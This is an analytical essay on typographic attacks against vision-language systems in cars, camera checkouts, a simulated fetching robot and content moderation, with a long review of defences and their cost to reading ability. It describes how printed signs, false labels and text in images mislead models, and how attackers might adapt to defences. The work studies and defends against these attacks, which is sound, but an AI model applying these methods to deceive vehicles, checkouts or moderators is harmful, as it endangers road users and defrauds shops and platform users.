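Mobileye considers printed commands a problem only for a car that relies on one vision-language-action model for everything from sensing to control. The company told Ismail that its own system combines several models with mathematically provable safety limits. One component proposes a route, a second judges whether it is safe, and a third supplies an alternative. The company's maps also use information from other vehicles, so a new sign that other cars have ignored gets less weight. *Hackers trick Tesla into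 breaking speed limit by 50mph* reports that Mobileye made a similar argument after McAfee's test, saying that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone.

Waymo also has a separate layer of software that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a single end-to-end system adds risk. (Waymo competes with companies that rely on such systems.)

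These accounts describe how the companies designed their vehicles but don't include results from tests with adversarial signs. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are strong evidence of how its cars handle ordinary roads but much weaker evidence of how they handle sabotage, because probably very few people have tried to mislead them with printed text.

The design argument is persuasive when obeying a sign would cause a collision. If a sign tells a car to drive on while people are crossing, lidar and radar still detect the people, and a separate safety check can reject the path. CHAI's signs made DriveLM choose dangerous actions of this kind, but that experiment had no such check. Ismail's article therefore overstates the result when it says the study showed that signs can push a car through redundant safety measures.

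Cross-checking helps much less when the sign itself is the main evidence. Mobileye illustrates its approach with a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar on whether to brake, but radar and lidar cannot read a speed limit or the words "road closed". Information from other cars takes time to accumulate, so it does little to protect the first vehicles that meet a new sign. The system also cannot reject a sign just because it is new, since real roadworks signs are new too.

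Waymo's example of a burning vehicle shows the same difficulty. The language model is useful there because it can recommend a detour even when the road's geometry does not require one, but a false closure sign might lead it to make the same recommendation. The detour would be lawful and collision-free, so the validation layer might accept it. The likely result is a delay or a blocked street, which is far less serious than a crash but could matter if it affected many taxis at once.

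The opposing view, that the risk grows as language models enter planning, rests on two kinds of evidence. Experiments such as CHAI and the comparison by Chung and colleagues show that written words can change a driving model's answers, but they used research systems and mostly edited pictures, with no separate safety software. The second kind of evidence comes from deployment. Li Auto's VLA already takes part in steering and speed control, and Tesla plans to extend its reasoning component to all behaviours. This shows that such models are gaining influence over driving, but not that a roadside sign can mislead the ones in these cars.

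The study by Wang and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that laboratory success rates will hold on the road. But their 6.67 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often printed instructions would mislead a car, because it comes from testing whether meaningless patterns could hide real signs. Readable text may transfer better between models, and a false sign has several chances to mislead a car that stores the signs it detects.

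A printed order therefore seems unlikely to make a robotaxi with independent collision checks hit someone. A false closure or speed limit is a more plausible threat, since the other sensors provide so little information about either. For cars with a VLA, the risk depends on how much of the model's plan other software can block and how quickly the driver notices a mistake. Closed-track tests of complete production cars, with readable signs and with ordinary signs for comparison, would be much more informative than the companies' assurances or further experiments on isolated models.

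## Shop checkouts, object-handling robots and content moderation

Shops had trouble with false labels long before they had cameras that could read text. At an ordinary self-checkout, a scanner converts the barcode into a product number, and the till looks up the name and price in a database. The last digit of the number helps detect misreadings, but a genuine barcode taken from a cheaper product still passes this check.

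A group allegedly exploited this at Home Depot stores in 11 Florida counties. According to the Florida Attorney General, they put the barcode of a $9.98 floor patch on buckets of roof sealant worth $248 to $445, usually 4 to 16 buckets at a time. Fortune (2024) reports a total of 281 buckets in more than 25 incidents over three years. Daily Hive's *Canadian faces fraud charges for switching price tags at Shoppers Drug Mart* (2026) reports that police in Ontario accuse a man of a similar switch with $97 cases of baby formula at four shops within an hour.

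These frauds don't involve a machine that interprets words. A till with a camera could detect that a bucket of sealant doesn't look like a floor patch. But if it identifies the bucket partly by the name on it, a thief could try changing the name too.

### How a camera-assisted checkout identifies goods

In *Connecting Stores From Edge to Cloud*, McIntosh, who runs in-store products at the American grocery company Instacart, describes its Caper Cart shopping trolley. Cameras point into the basket, a scale weighs the contents, and other sensors track where the trolley is in the shop. A processor on the trolley analyses the pictures immediately, while vision-language encoders in the cloud examine longer stretches of video. The software combines all this information into a list of what the shopper has taken.

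The signals often conflict. The weight reading takes one to three seconds to settle after each change, and hands cover labels. NVIDIA, which makes the processor, claims that the combined sensors catch swapped items that a barcode scanner or cameras alone would miss, but gives no detection rate.

Amazon's Dash Cart is a similar trolley with a barcode scanner, cameras and weight sensors. Its Just Walk Out shops don't use scanning.

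A printed label affects some of these signals but not others:

| Signal | What it contributes | What a false label can do |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode | Product number | Supply another product's number |
| Package text | Name, variety and size | Name another product |
| Picture | Shape, colours and logo | Cover part of the design, or pull an encoder towards the written name |
| Weight | Agreement with the catalogue | Nothing |
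| Position in the shop | Which shelf the item probably came from | Nothing |

McIntosh doesn't explain how much the printed name affects the final decision. The SCAM photographs showed that CLIP-type encoders can give a written word more influence than the object, but he doesn't identify the encoders in the trolley.

False labels could also get into the training data. According to Instacart's *Turning Data into Velocity*, the trolleys save pictures when they detect both a hand movement and a barcode. A vision-language model and other models propose labels for the items and barcodes, and people correct them. If someone had stuck a false name on a product and the person checking the picture accepted it, the next version of the model could learn from the mistake. This is conjecture, and one picture among millions would probably have little effect.

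Another Instacart product relies more openly on text. Instacart's *From Print to Digital* describes software that cuts up pictures of shops' weekly flyers and uses OCR and language models to match each item with the catalogue. A misreading could link an offer to the wrong product, but the software doesn't determine what a shopper pays at the till.

### Two bottles that differ only in name

A checkout that identified goods by their appearance and ignored writing as a precaution could not distinguish products whose labels differ only in the name. Suppose a shop sells olive oil for €12 and sunflower oil for €4 in dark bottles of the same shape, with labels that are otherwise identical. The oils have almost the same density, so the weights of two 750-millilitre bottles differ by only about 5 grams.

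A checkout can combine its evidence about a bottle as odds:

odds of olive to sunflower = prior odds × weight ratio × picture ratio × text ratio × barcode ratio

Each ratio is the probability of that evidence if the bottle contains olive oil, divided by its probability if it contains sunflower oil. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals go wrong independently. For these bottles, the weight ratio is about 1, and so is the picture ratio if we leave out the writing. If the shop sells equal numbers of both, a checkout that has no barcode and ignores text will get half of them wrong.

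Now suppose the camera reads the name correctly on 99 per cent of honest bottles, and one bottle in 1,000 carries a false name that always works. The error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 100% = 1.1%

Ignoring the writing would reduce the shop's errors only if nearly half of all bottles had false names. But some errors cost the shop more than others. Accidental misreadings overcharge some customers and undercharge others, while a thief always relabels an expensive bottle to pay less for it.

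A barcode helps if the thief hasn't changed it. If the barcode favours olive oil by 999 to 1 and the false name favours sunflower oil by 99 to 1, the combined odds still favour olive oil by about 10 to 1, and the conflict is a good reason to call a member of staff. But the thief could stick on a new barcode as well as a new name. Both signals would then favour sunflower oil, and the bottle's weight wouldn't distinguish the two oils. The shelf the bottle came from might still reveal the swap.

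*Unitail* (2022), a collection of shop photographs for testing recognition software, notes that many fine-grained product categories depend on text, and it excludes products too blurred to identify. The model in *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020) used both appearance and printed words to sort drinks such as ginger ale and root beer. The same approach classified a picture of a school as a theatre after OCR misread the writing and the building offered too few visual clues.

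Packages are hard to read even when they carry no adversarial text. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) lists glare, curved surfaces, crowded layouts and small print among the difficulties. Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, tested 190 open models on telling grocery products apart, without training them for the task. Models trained on filtered web data did up to 16.6 per cent better than models trained on raw data, a bigger gain than doubling the model's size produced, but they still lacked precision.

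That advice could have a drawback, because the most accurate model for groceries isn't necessarily the safest. Westerhoff and colleagues found that encoders trained on one kind of filtered data were easier to mislead with a sticky note.

### What tests on shops have measured

No one seems to have published measurements of how a commercial checkout handles readable false labels. The closest experiment used computed patches in a mock shop. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) put products on a shelf in front of a webcam and trained their own detectors, one for 21 kinds of snack and one for 10 kinds of fruit. They printed patches computed with full access to these detectors and recorded 150 consecutive frames for each combination of product and patch.

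| Purpose of the patch | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a product | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Make the detector find a product that isn't there | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Turn one product into another | 10.1% | 10.2% |

The figures are average success rates per frame. As a control, the team put a random pattern on one snack and one piece of fruit, and the detector failed to recognise the snack in only four frames and the fruit in only two. Most of the hiding effect therefore probably comes from the computed design rather than from covering the product.

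To pay a lower price, an attacker must make the detector mistake one product for another. This rarely worked on average, though success depended heavily on the target product. It was also much harder without access to the detector. In digital tests, snack patches computed on a different detector changed the detected product about 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random noise. Na and colleagues could improve their black-box results by first training a copy of the shop's model on its outputs. They also mention earlier patch tests on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com, which also aimed to hide products.

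These rates don't apply to readable labels. A detector trained only to recognise 21 snacks has no general ability to read, so a printed name would probably affect it only by covering part of the package. An encoder or vision-language model might respond to the name much more strongly.

Even then, a thief has little reason to put a false name on a product where customers scan barcodes. Swapping the barcode always gives the wrong price unless another sensor or a person detects the swap, and it requires no knowledge of the model. False names would be more useful in shops without scanning, although hiding the product in a bag might be easier.

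### A simulated robot that fetches a sticker

A robot that fetches objects faces much the same recognition problem as a checkout, but its mistakes can put the wrong object in someone's hand. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied this in the indoor simulator Habitat. They describe their results as physical, but they used no real robot.

The simulated robot has to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a destination and put it down. Its usual detector, DETIC, isn't vulnerable to written words, so the researchers added CLIP. DETIC finds the objects in view, and CLIP scores how well a picture of each one matches the name of the wanted object. If the highest score exceeds 0.28, the robot treats that object as its target. Without stickers, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and the others between 0.17 and 0.25.

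The attack used a single sticker with the name of the object the robot had to find. Iranmanesh and Liu placed the sticker along the robot's expected route, closer to the start than the real object was.

The team's main difficulty was that the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks even without an attack. It failed to find the object in 860, to pick it up in 159, to reach the destination in 121 and to put the object down in 49. The team kept the 10 successes and the 49 tasks that failed only at the last step, so that any new error would be due to the sticker.

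The attack succeeded in 40 of those 59 tasks (67.8 per cent), including 7 of the 10 that the robot had previously completed. Iranmanesh and Liu call the overall rate exact because they tested every suitable task. It is exact for this benchmark, but for similar tasks elsewhere, the result is compatible with an attack success rate of about 55 to 78 per cent.

In 37 of the 40 successes, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly behind a knife and appeared in the same crop, so CLIP gave the knife the name on the sticker. The robot put down what it was carrying at the destination in only seven of the 40 cases. In the other 33, it failed at the last step, as it had before the attack.

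All 19 failed attacks failed at recognition. The sticker never scored above 0.28, which the researchers attribute to the viewing angle, obstructions or a poor crop. None failed at grasping, but the experiment was unlikely to produce such a failure because the team had already excluded the 159 tasks in which the robot couldn't pick up the object, and the simulator lets the robot take anything close enough without modelling the contact. A real gripper might be unable to lift a thin sticker, so the 37 cases may overstate the risk, and the knives are a more realistic danger.

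Like the cars that remember traffic signs, the robot stores each label it recognises in a three-dimensional map made of 5-centimetre cells, and it doesn't check the label again before grasping. In several runs, it recognised the sticker early, explored for a few more seconds and then went back for it.

The researchers added this vulnerability themselves, so its relevance depends on how many real robots identify objects this way. They cite TidyBot, a research robot that tidies rooms, as one example. They also misled a navigation system called EmbCLIP but give no success rate. The tests with printed notes beside a robot arm examined only the model's plans, so neither experiment made a real arm pick up the wrong object.

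### How platforms check pictures

In content moderation, the attacker can upload an image file directly, so distance, blur and lighting no longer get in the way. Large platforms typically combine four checks:

- An image classifier scores the picture for categories such as nudity or violence.
- OCR extracts any writing, and a text classifier scores the words.
- Matching software reduces the picture to a short string of bits and compares it with the strings of images that the platform has already banned. A small number of differing bits counts as a match.
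- People review uncertain cases and some appeals.

Each check can miss content that another is meant to catch. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) explain in *Old Tricks, New Models* that OpenAI's moderation service checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only typed text for hate and harassment. If a platform submits a photograph of a hateful placard without extracting the words, the service doesn't check it for hate. Matching can treat two memes with the same photograph and different captions as the same, because their bit strings can be similar even if only one is hateful.

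Checking the image and the text separately also misses meanings that come from the two together. An ordinary photograph and an ordinary sentence can be insulting when combined, which is why researchers built the Hateful Memes collection.

Scene text can cause two errors: the platform lets harmful material through, or it removes harmless material. Suppose it runs the three automatic checks and flags a picture if any of them objects. If check *i* misses a share mᵢ of harmful pictures and wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless ones, and the checks err independently, then

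harmful pictures passed = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

harmless pictures flagged = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

Suppose a platform runs three independent checks on each picture and flags the picture if any check does. With invented rates, where each check misses 20 per cent of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the platform passes 0.8 per cent of harmful pictures and flags about 3 per cent of harmless ones. If one picture in 1,000 is harmful, a million uploads produce about 992 correct flags and 29,700 wrong ones, which is too many errors for the platform to remove flagged pictures without review.

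The estimate that the platform misses 0.8 per cent of harmful pictures is too low when the harm is entirely in the words. The image classifier may not flag a plain background, and a new slogan has no match in the database. The platform then depends on OCR and the text classifier alone, and misses close to 20 per cent of such pictures.

### Harmful text that gets through

Published tests suggest that moderation software has trouble with writing in images even when it isn't hidden. *Old Tricks, New Models* reports that simple alterations to an image sometimes changed the verdict from unsafe to safe in all three commercial services it tested, though it didn't test adding words to a scene. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) is mainly about optical illusions, but it also includes hateful messages shown plainly. The best classifier, Q16, was 69.6 per cent accurate on hate speech and 84.6 per cent accurate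 on hate symbols. The other classifiers, including four commercial services, did no better. Limited coverage of hate in images may partly explain these results.

A separate OCR stage may help moderation systems catch harmful text in images. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety system that combines an image classifier, OCR and a language model. Its developers tested it on 44 images whose safety depended mainly on the words. It flagged all 25 harmful images, while ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model from Google, flagged 21 (84 per cent).

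Only 60 per cent of ShieldGemma's flags were correct, so it must have flagged 35 images, including 14 of the 19 harmless ones. KidsNanny's perfect score comes from its developers' own test, and a system that misses one harmful image in ten would still catch all 25 about 7 per cent of the time.

OCR also makes ordinary mistakes. *ArPoMeme* (2026) describes a collection of Arabic political memes whose text was copied out by a vision-language model, which was 83.2 per cent accurate in a check of 200 memes. Because 83.2 per cent of 200 isn't a whole number, the score may not be a simple count of memes. Generated pictures add misspelt and distorted lettering. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) suggests that this may keep moderation systems from catching part of a harmful message, but that is an interpretation of examples, not a measured effect.

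### Harmless pictures that disappear

The clearest documented incident involved no attacker. In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five showing uncovered nipples, which Facebook's rules allowed for this purpose. An automated system removed the post. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Facebook restored the post in December, after breast cancer awareness month had ended.

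The company, now called Meta, deployed better detection of such text in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, this sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The change had a real effect, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those posts were harmless. Wrongful removals have continued. The Oversight Board (2025) reported 15 more breast-cancer posts that Meta had taken down, although its summary doesn't attribute the removals to misread text.

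But if certain words make a system more lenient, someone can add them to a picture that breaks the rules. Sending posts with such words to a person, as Meta did, is safer than approving them automatically.

It is still conjecture that misleading labels work against real moderation systems. Concern about hateful-content detectors inspired *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, but its experiments used ordinary object photographs from ImageNet, a standard research dataset.

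### Control, retries and review

The same printed word poses a different risk in each setting, partly because the people who can place it differ.

| Setting | Who can add the text | Opportunity to retry | Who is harmed | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Anyone beside the road | Many passing cars, but the attacker may not see the result | Passengers and other road users | A driver, if there is one |
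| Checkout | Manufacturers, staff and shoppers | Each visit, with some risk of being caught | The shop, or a customer who pays too much | Staff, on some purchases |
| Household robot | Residents, visitors and workers | Few, unless the attacker lives there | The household | Possibly none before the robot acts |
| Moderation | The person uploading the picture | Many, often from anywhere | Viewers, or users whose posts disappear | Some flagged posts and appeals |

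The number of possible retries matters less than what happens after a failed one. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success and a probability *c* of getting the attacker stopped, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance of succeeding before being stopped is

p / (p + c)

If *p* is 10 per cent, a shopper with a 20 per cent risk per attempt succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, while an uploader with a 1 per cent risk succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. The uploader can also learn from each attempt by seeing whether the picture stays online.

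A shop's advantage depends on staff noticing. ACT Policing (2025) says that staff at a Canberra shop stopped a woman who had allegedly stuck printed barcodes on goods, but also that the shop had already banned her. The staff may have recognised her rather than noticed the stickers. The Independent's *Shopper jailed for ‘ticket switching’ at self-checkout after using trick 35 times* reports that a Florida man allegedly used a similar trick 35 times before his arrest.

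Human review also helps more in some settings than in others. A moderator who opens the breast-cancer post can read its title and correct the mistake, but a shop assistant who picks up a carefully relabelled bottle of olive oil has only the false label to go by, unless the shop's records show which shelf it came from.

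## Defences, and what they cost in reading ability

A checkout system that ignored all writing would resist false labels, but it would also confuse two oils whose bottles differ only in name. A useful defence must let the system read text that matters to its task, while preventing it from substituting the words for what the picture shows or following them as instructions just because they are in view.

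In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) measured the first two parts of this aim together, using 3,166 photographs that already contain writing. For each photograph, they asked a model about an object and about the writing, then repeated both questions after digitally adding a misleading word. A model that ignores all text does well on the object questions but badly on the reading questions. The test contains no orders, so it can't show whether a defence stops a model from obeying a sign.

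### Asking a better question

The simplest defence changes only the words that accompany the picture. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this on both kinds of model in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*. For CLIP, they added captions that mention the writing, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". Accuracy on attacked images rose by 30 per cent for a small CLIP model and 58 per cent for a larger one. However, writing such a caption requires knowing which word is in the picture, so in practice the system would also need OCR.

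The team tested LLaVA 1.5 on 1,570 images and questions about objects, colours, numbers and general knowledge. A misleading word cut accuracy by 42.07 points, from 87.3 to 45.2 per cent. The best prompt told the model to describe the picture in detail, look again for anything it had missed, and then answer "unaffected by typographic texts". With this prompt, the loss fell to 13.90 points and accuracy on clean images rose to 92.0 per cent.

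Most of the improvement came from asking the model for a description. Without the phrase about typographic texts, the same prompt left a loss of 18.2 points. Adding that phrase to a prompt that asked for no description reduced the loss only from 31.6 to 30.1 points. Perhaps the model gives the written word less weight once it has described the visible object.

The result did not carry over well to other models. Waseda and colleagues tested this kind of prompt on six open models, and accuracy on questions about objects in attacked images rose for four but fell for two. On Qwen3-VL it fell from 72.4 to 64.0 per cent. Reading got worse in five of the six, by as much as 13 points on Qwen2.5-VL, probably because the prompt directs the model towards objects and colours even when the question is about a word. The extra description also doubled the time per answer.

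### Altering the encoder

Several defences apply to CLIP-type encoders. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) leaves CLIP unchanged and adds an artificial word before each category name. The word is a learned vector with no spelling. Training adjusts it so that "a photo of a [prefix] clock" matches clocks even when they carry false labels, while a second term in the objective keeps "[prefix] clock" close in meaning to "clock". In one version, average accuracy on photographs of real attacks rose from 46.8 to 63.1 per cent, and accuracy on ten ordinary image collections fell by about 1 point.

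Since CLIP's weights stay the same, anyone who leaves out the prefix gets the original model, with all its reading ability and vulnerability to misleading text. The loss of reading ability therefore depends on whether the operator knows when to leave the prefix out.

PAINT, short for "patching with interpolation", does change the weights. Its developers first train a copy of the model on pictures with false words pasted on, then mix the two sets of weights. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the formula:

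θ_patched = α θ_original + (1 − α) θ_retrained

The patched model averages the weights of the original model and a retrained copy, and α is the original's share. If a weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the copy, α = 0.5 makes it 0.4. A value of α near 1 preserves the model's old abilities, and a value near 0 gives more protection. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), training on images with pasted words raised a ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on photographs of real attacks by 41 percentage points, although the training had not included those categories of object. Using the same method to teach CLIP to count or to answer questions about pictures lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1 point. But ImageNet tests object recognition, so its scores would barely reflect a loss of reading ability, which training a model to disregard words could plausibly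 cause.

Hufe and colleagues switched off the attention heads that carry information about writing into CLIP's image vector. Their method, Dyslexify, starts with the heads that attend most to text and stops before accuracy on clean images falls by 1 percentage point.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* looks for such heads without labelled pictures. The method in this 2026 paper draws random directions in the space of a head's outputs, on the assumption that some will line up with a concept such as lettering. For each direction, it calculates how strongly patch *j* pushes the head's output that way:

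effect of patch *j* = aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Here aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how much of the concept the patch carries, and F is the attention-weighted average over all patches. Because the researchers pasted the words in themselves, they know which patches contain text. They average the positive effects inside and outside the text and calculate

text score = M_text / (M_text + M_rest)

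The method classes a head as a text head if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, then moves all of that head's attention from the patches to the class token. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute per model.

The same paper compares three of these defences on five CLIP models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are collections of attack photographs. For the fourth, an image generator added misleading neon signs, billboards and other lettering to ordinary pictures.

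| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Painted-in signs | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Concept localisation | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

This comparison used only a small sample of images to select Dyslexify's attention heads. With the full set, Dyslexify scored 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 on the first three collections, which reduces the newer method's average lead on them from 6.8 to 4.6 points.

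All of these defences cause little loss in the clean-image column, which measures only whether a model can name objects. Hufe and colleagues also tested whether their altered models could read, by showing them pictures of single words with a short list of possible readings. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the other four lost between 12 and 30 points. The team recommends these models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. The paper on concept localisation reports no reading test, but its method suppresses the same sort of head, so a similar loss is likely.

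For comparison, Hufe and colleagues tried finding the text with OCR software and blurring it. This beat Dyslexify on pasted words for all five models. For ViT-G, accuracy on attacked images rose from 46.7 to 79.6 per cent with blurring and to 68.8 per cent with Dyslexify, and blurring changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.3 points. The drawback is that the software has to search every picture for text. But another part of the system can still read the original picture, whereas switching off heads makes the encoder worse at reading everything.

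An encoder could also take instructions about what to look for. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one that represents either the object or the writing, depending on a phrase supplied with the picture. An instruction to ignore text made it more resistant to a false label in the middle of the image. This approach preserves reading ability, but someone must choose the instruction before knowing whether the text is useful.

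None of these encoder defences is easy to apply to the big commercial models. *QuISE* points out that Defense-Prefix needs a list of category names, while PAINT and Dyslexify need access to the model's internals. Encoder changes also seem to do little for models that answer in words. Concept localisation raised the accuracy of seven vision-language models on attacked object questions by 0.01 to 1.73 points. The patch vectors can still carry the word to the language model.

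### Training a model when to read

Waseda and colleagues got much larger gains by training the vision-language model itself. They compared two training sets of 16,000 examples each. In one, every question was about an object and every picture had a false word added. In the other, half the examples were like that, and half asked the model to read text in a picture that had a contradictory phrase elsewhere.

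Each cell below gives a model's accuracy on multiple-choice object questions with a misleading word, followed by its accuracy on reading questions with no added text.

| Model | No defence | Object questions only | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 73.7% / 49.5% | 98.1% / 30.3% | 97.9% / 53.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 68.3% / 54.5% | 97.6% / 15.3% | 97.0% / 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 65.9% / 84.6% | 99.0% / 80.9% | 98.5% / 84.3% |
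| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 72.4% / 84.0% | 98.7% / 68.5% | 98.7% / 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 59.2% / 65.5% | 98.8% / 58.5% | 98.6% / 81.3% |
| SmolVLM, 2B | 51.3% / 72.3% | 94.9% / 35.4% | 93.3% / 68.9% |

Object-only training protected the models but damaged their reading, severely for the larger LLaVA. Balanced training protected them almost as well, and no model lost more than 3.4 points in reading. It also helped when the added text contradicted the text in the question. Qwen2.5-VL answered 85.3 per cent of those questions correctly, up from 78.1. Accuracy on clean object questions rose slightly for all six models.

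This seems to be the best evidence so far that a model can resist false labels and still read, but one detail in the results suggests that the trained models may have learned a shortcut.

A model that ignored the added word would score the same with and without it. After object-only training, all six models scored higher with the most confusing words than on clean pictures, and four did after balanced training. Qwen2.5-VL with object-only training scored 99.7 per cent with the confusing words and 98.4 per cent on clean pictures.

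The likely reason is that the added word always named one of the wrong options. A model could learn to rule out whatever option is written in the picture, which makes the question easier. If that happened, an attacker could push the model away from the right answer by writing an object's true name on it. Pasting correct names onto the same pictures would show whether the model had learned this.

The team also tried training only part of each model. Training the language model alone worked almost as well as training the whole model, but training the encoder alone left Qwen2.5-VL slightly worse than before, at 62.3 per cent on attacked object questions. This fits Westerhoff and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models with larger language models are less susceptible to misleading words. Deciding whether a word is relevant requires knowing the question, and a standard encoder processes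 the image without access to the question.

### Covering the text and asking again

A system can also leave the model alone and ask it the same question twice, once with the original picture and once with the text covered. Suppose the question is "What is this?" and the model behaves as one would expect in three cases:

| Scene | Answer with text | Answer with text covered | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
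| Apple with a note saying "iPod" | iPod | Apple | Covered |
| Genuine box of paracetamol | Paracetamol, 500 mg | A white box | With text |
| Real stop sign | Stop sign | Stop sign | Either |

Covering the text changes the answer for both the apple and the medicine, but only the apple carries a misleading word. A system that always used the answer from the covered image would identify the apple correctly but lose the medicine's name and strength. The answer for the stop sign stays the same because its shape and colour identify it. The answer for a speed-limit sign would change, since covering the number leaves just a red circle.

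A model giving the same answer with and without the text doesn't prove that the text is genuine. A stop sign printed on a billboard still looks like a stop sign when its letters are removed, so both answers can mislead a car into braking for it.

When covering the text in a picture changes a model's answer, the probability that the text is an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that one picture in 1,000 contains misleading text, and that covering the text changes the answer for 90 per cent of those pictures and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 pictures, the answer would change for 90 with misleading text and 4,995 without it. Attacks would account for fewer than 2 per cent of the changed answers, so a changed answer is a reason to check the picture but is not enough to justify rejecting its text.

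The system can narrow this down by checking whether the two answers are compatible. Nothing can be both an apple and an iPod, but a white box can contain paracetamol. This rule would accept the genuine box, but it would also accept a white box with the wrong drug's name on it, because the picture with its text covered contains no evidence against the name.

*QuISE* replaces the text instead of covering it. It finds the text that most influences the model's answer and makes two edited pictures, each with a different replacement word unrelated to the question or the scene. It changes the original answer only if the model gives the same valid answer to both edited pictures. If "violin" and "umbrella" replace "iPod", the model should answer "apple" both times, and the system would switch to "apple". On the medicine box, the model might answer "violin" once and "umbrella" once, so the system would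 keep "paracetamol".

This is a neat way to separate the two cases, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. But if the model described both edited boxes as "a white box", a rule based only on agreement would replace a precise answer with a vague one. And when the label is false and the picture contains no other clue, the method cannot find the right answer.

Both methods also depend on finding the text. A detector that misses a small or distorted word leaves the attack in place, and covering a large word can hide the object underneath. The detector may also miss logos that mislead a model without any lettering.

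### Limiting what a sign can do

To defend against printed instructions, the designer has to control what happens after the model reads them. One approach is to extract the text with OCR and pass it on in a separate field, labelled as text from the camera. This records where the words came from, which a plain image does not, and lets other software log or filter them.

Models don't reliably respect such marks, as the experiment on role tags showed. Converting a sign to typed text also separates the words from their surroundings, such as the billboard around a picture of a stop sign, and could give them more influence over a model such as GPT-4o.

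A stricter design passes the planner only values from a fixed list, such as "speed limit: 50". This blocks an instruction to ignore the user, because the list has no entry for it. But a false speed limit can still get through, as in McAfee's test with tape, and the system can no longer use a genuine sign with an unusual message, such as directions around a flooded street.

Designers can also restrict the actions that a sign may trigger by itself. Let *q* be the probability that the sign is false, C_obey the cost of obeying a false sign, and C_ignore the cost of ignoring a genuine one. Obeying is the better choice if

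q × C_obey < (1 − q) × C_ignore

Suppose a robot sees a "road closed" sign. Obeying a false sign would cause 1 unit of harm, from a short detour, and ignoring a genuine one would cause 100 units, from an accident. The robot should obey unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that the sign is false. For a "safe to land" sign the harms are roughly reversed, so a drone should rely on the sign only if the chance that it is false is below about 1 per cent.

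A system can reasonably become more cautious because of a sign alone, but it should need other evidence before becoming less cautious. Anyone can still stop or divert a system that follows this rule with a false warning, and the harm grows if one sign diverts hundreds of vehicles. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in fast traffic.

The other evidence has to come from something the attacker's text doesn't control:

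| Check | What it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map | An 85 mph limit on a residential street | Temporary signs, and roads that have changed |
| Barcode | A false name on a package | A package with a false barcode too |
| Weight | A heavy product labelled as a light one | Products that weigh the same |
| Radar or lidar | An order to drive towards a person | A false closure or speed limit |
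| A person | An apple labelled "iPod" | A sealed package, or a decision that can't wait |

Voting over several frames adds much less, because every frame shows the same sign. A car or robot that stores what it reads should run the check before storing the result, or it may act on a false sign long after passing it.

Each check also has a drawback. If a car's map overrides road signs, the car can't respond to new ones, and a shop that sends every disagreement to an assistant loses most of the benefit of automation. It makes sense to reserve slow checks for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as paying a bill or handing someone medicine.

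### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can do well against existing attacks and fail once attackers adjust to it. Security researchers therefore test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design knowing how it works. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this is standard practice but call it infeasible for Dyslexify, because an attacker can't use gradients to improve a written word.

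That reason isn't convincing, because CHAI found effective signs without gradients, by testing many phrases and colours and keeping the best. An attacker could do the same against Dyslexify, especially as Hufe and colleagues have publicly released the protected models. They also warn that someone could design images to draw more attention from the text heads, which is an adaptive attack.

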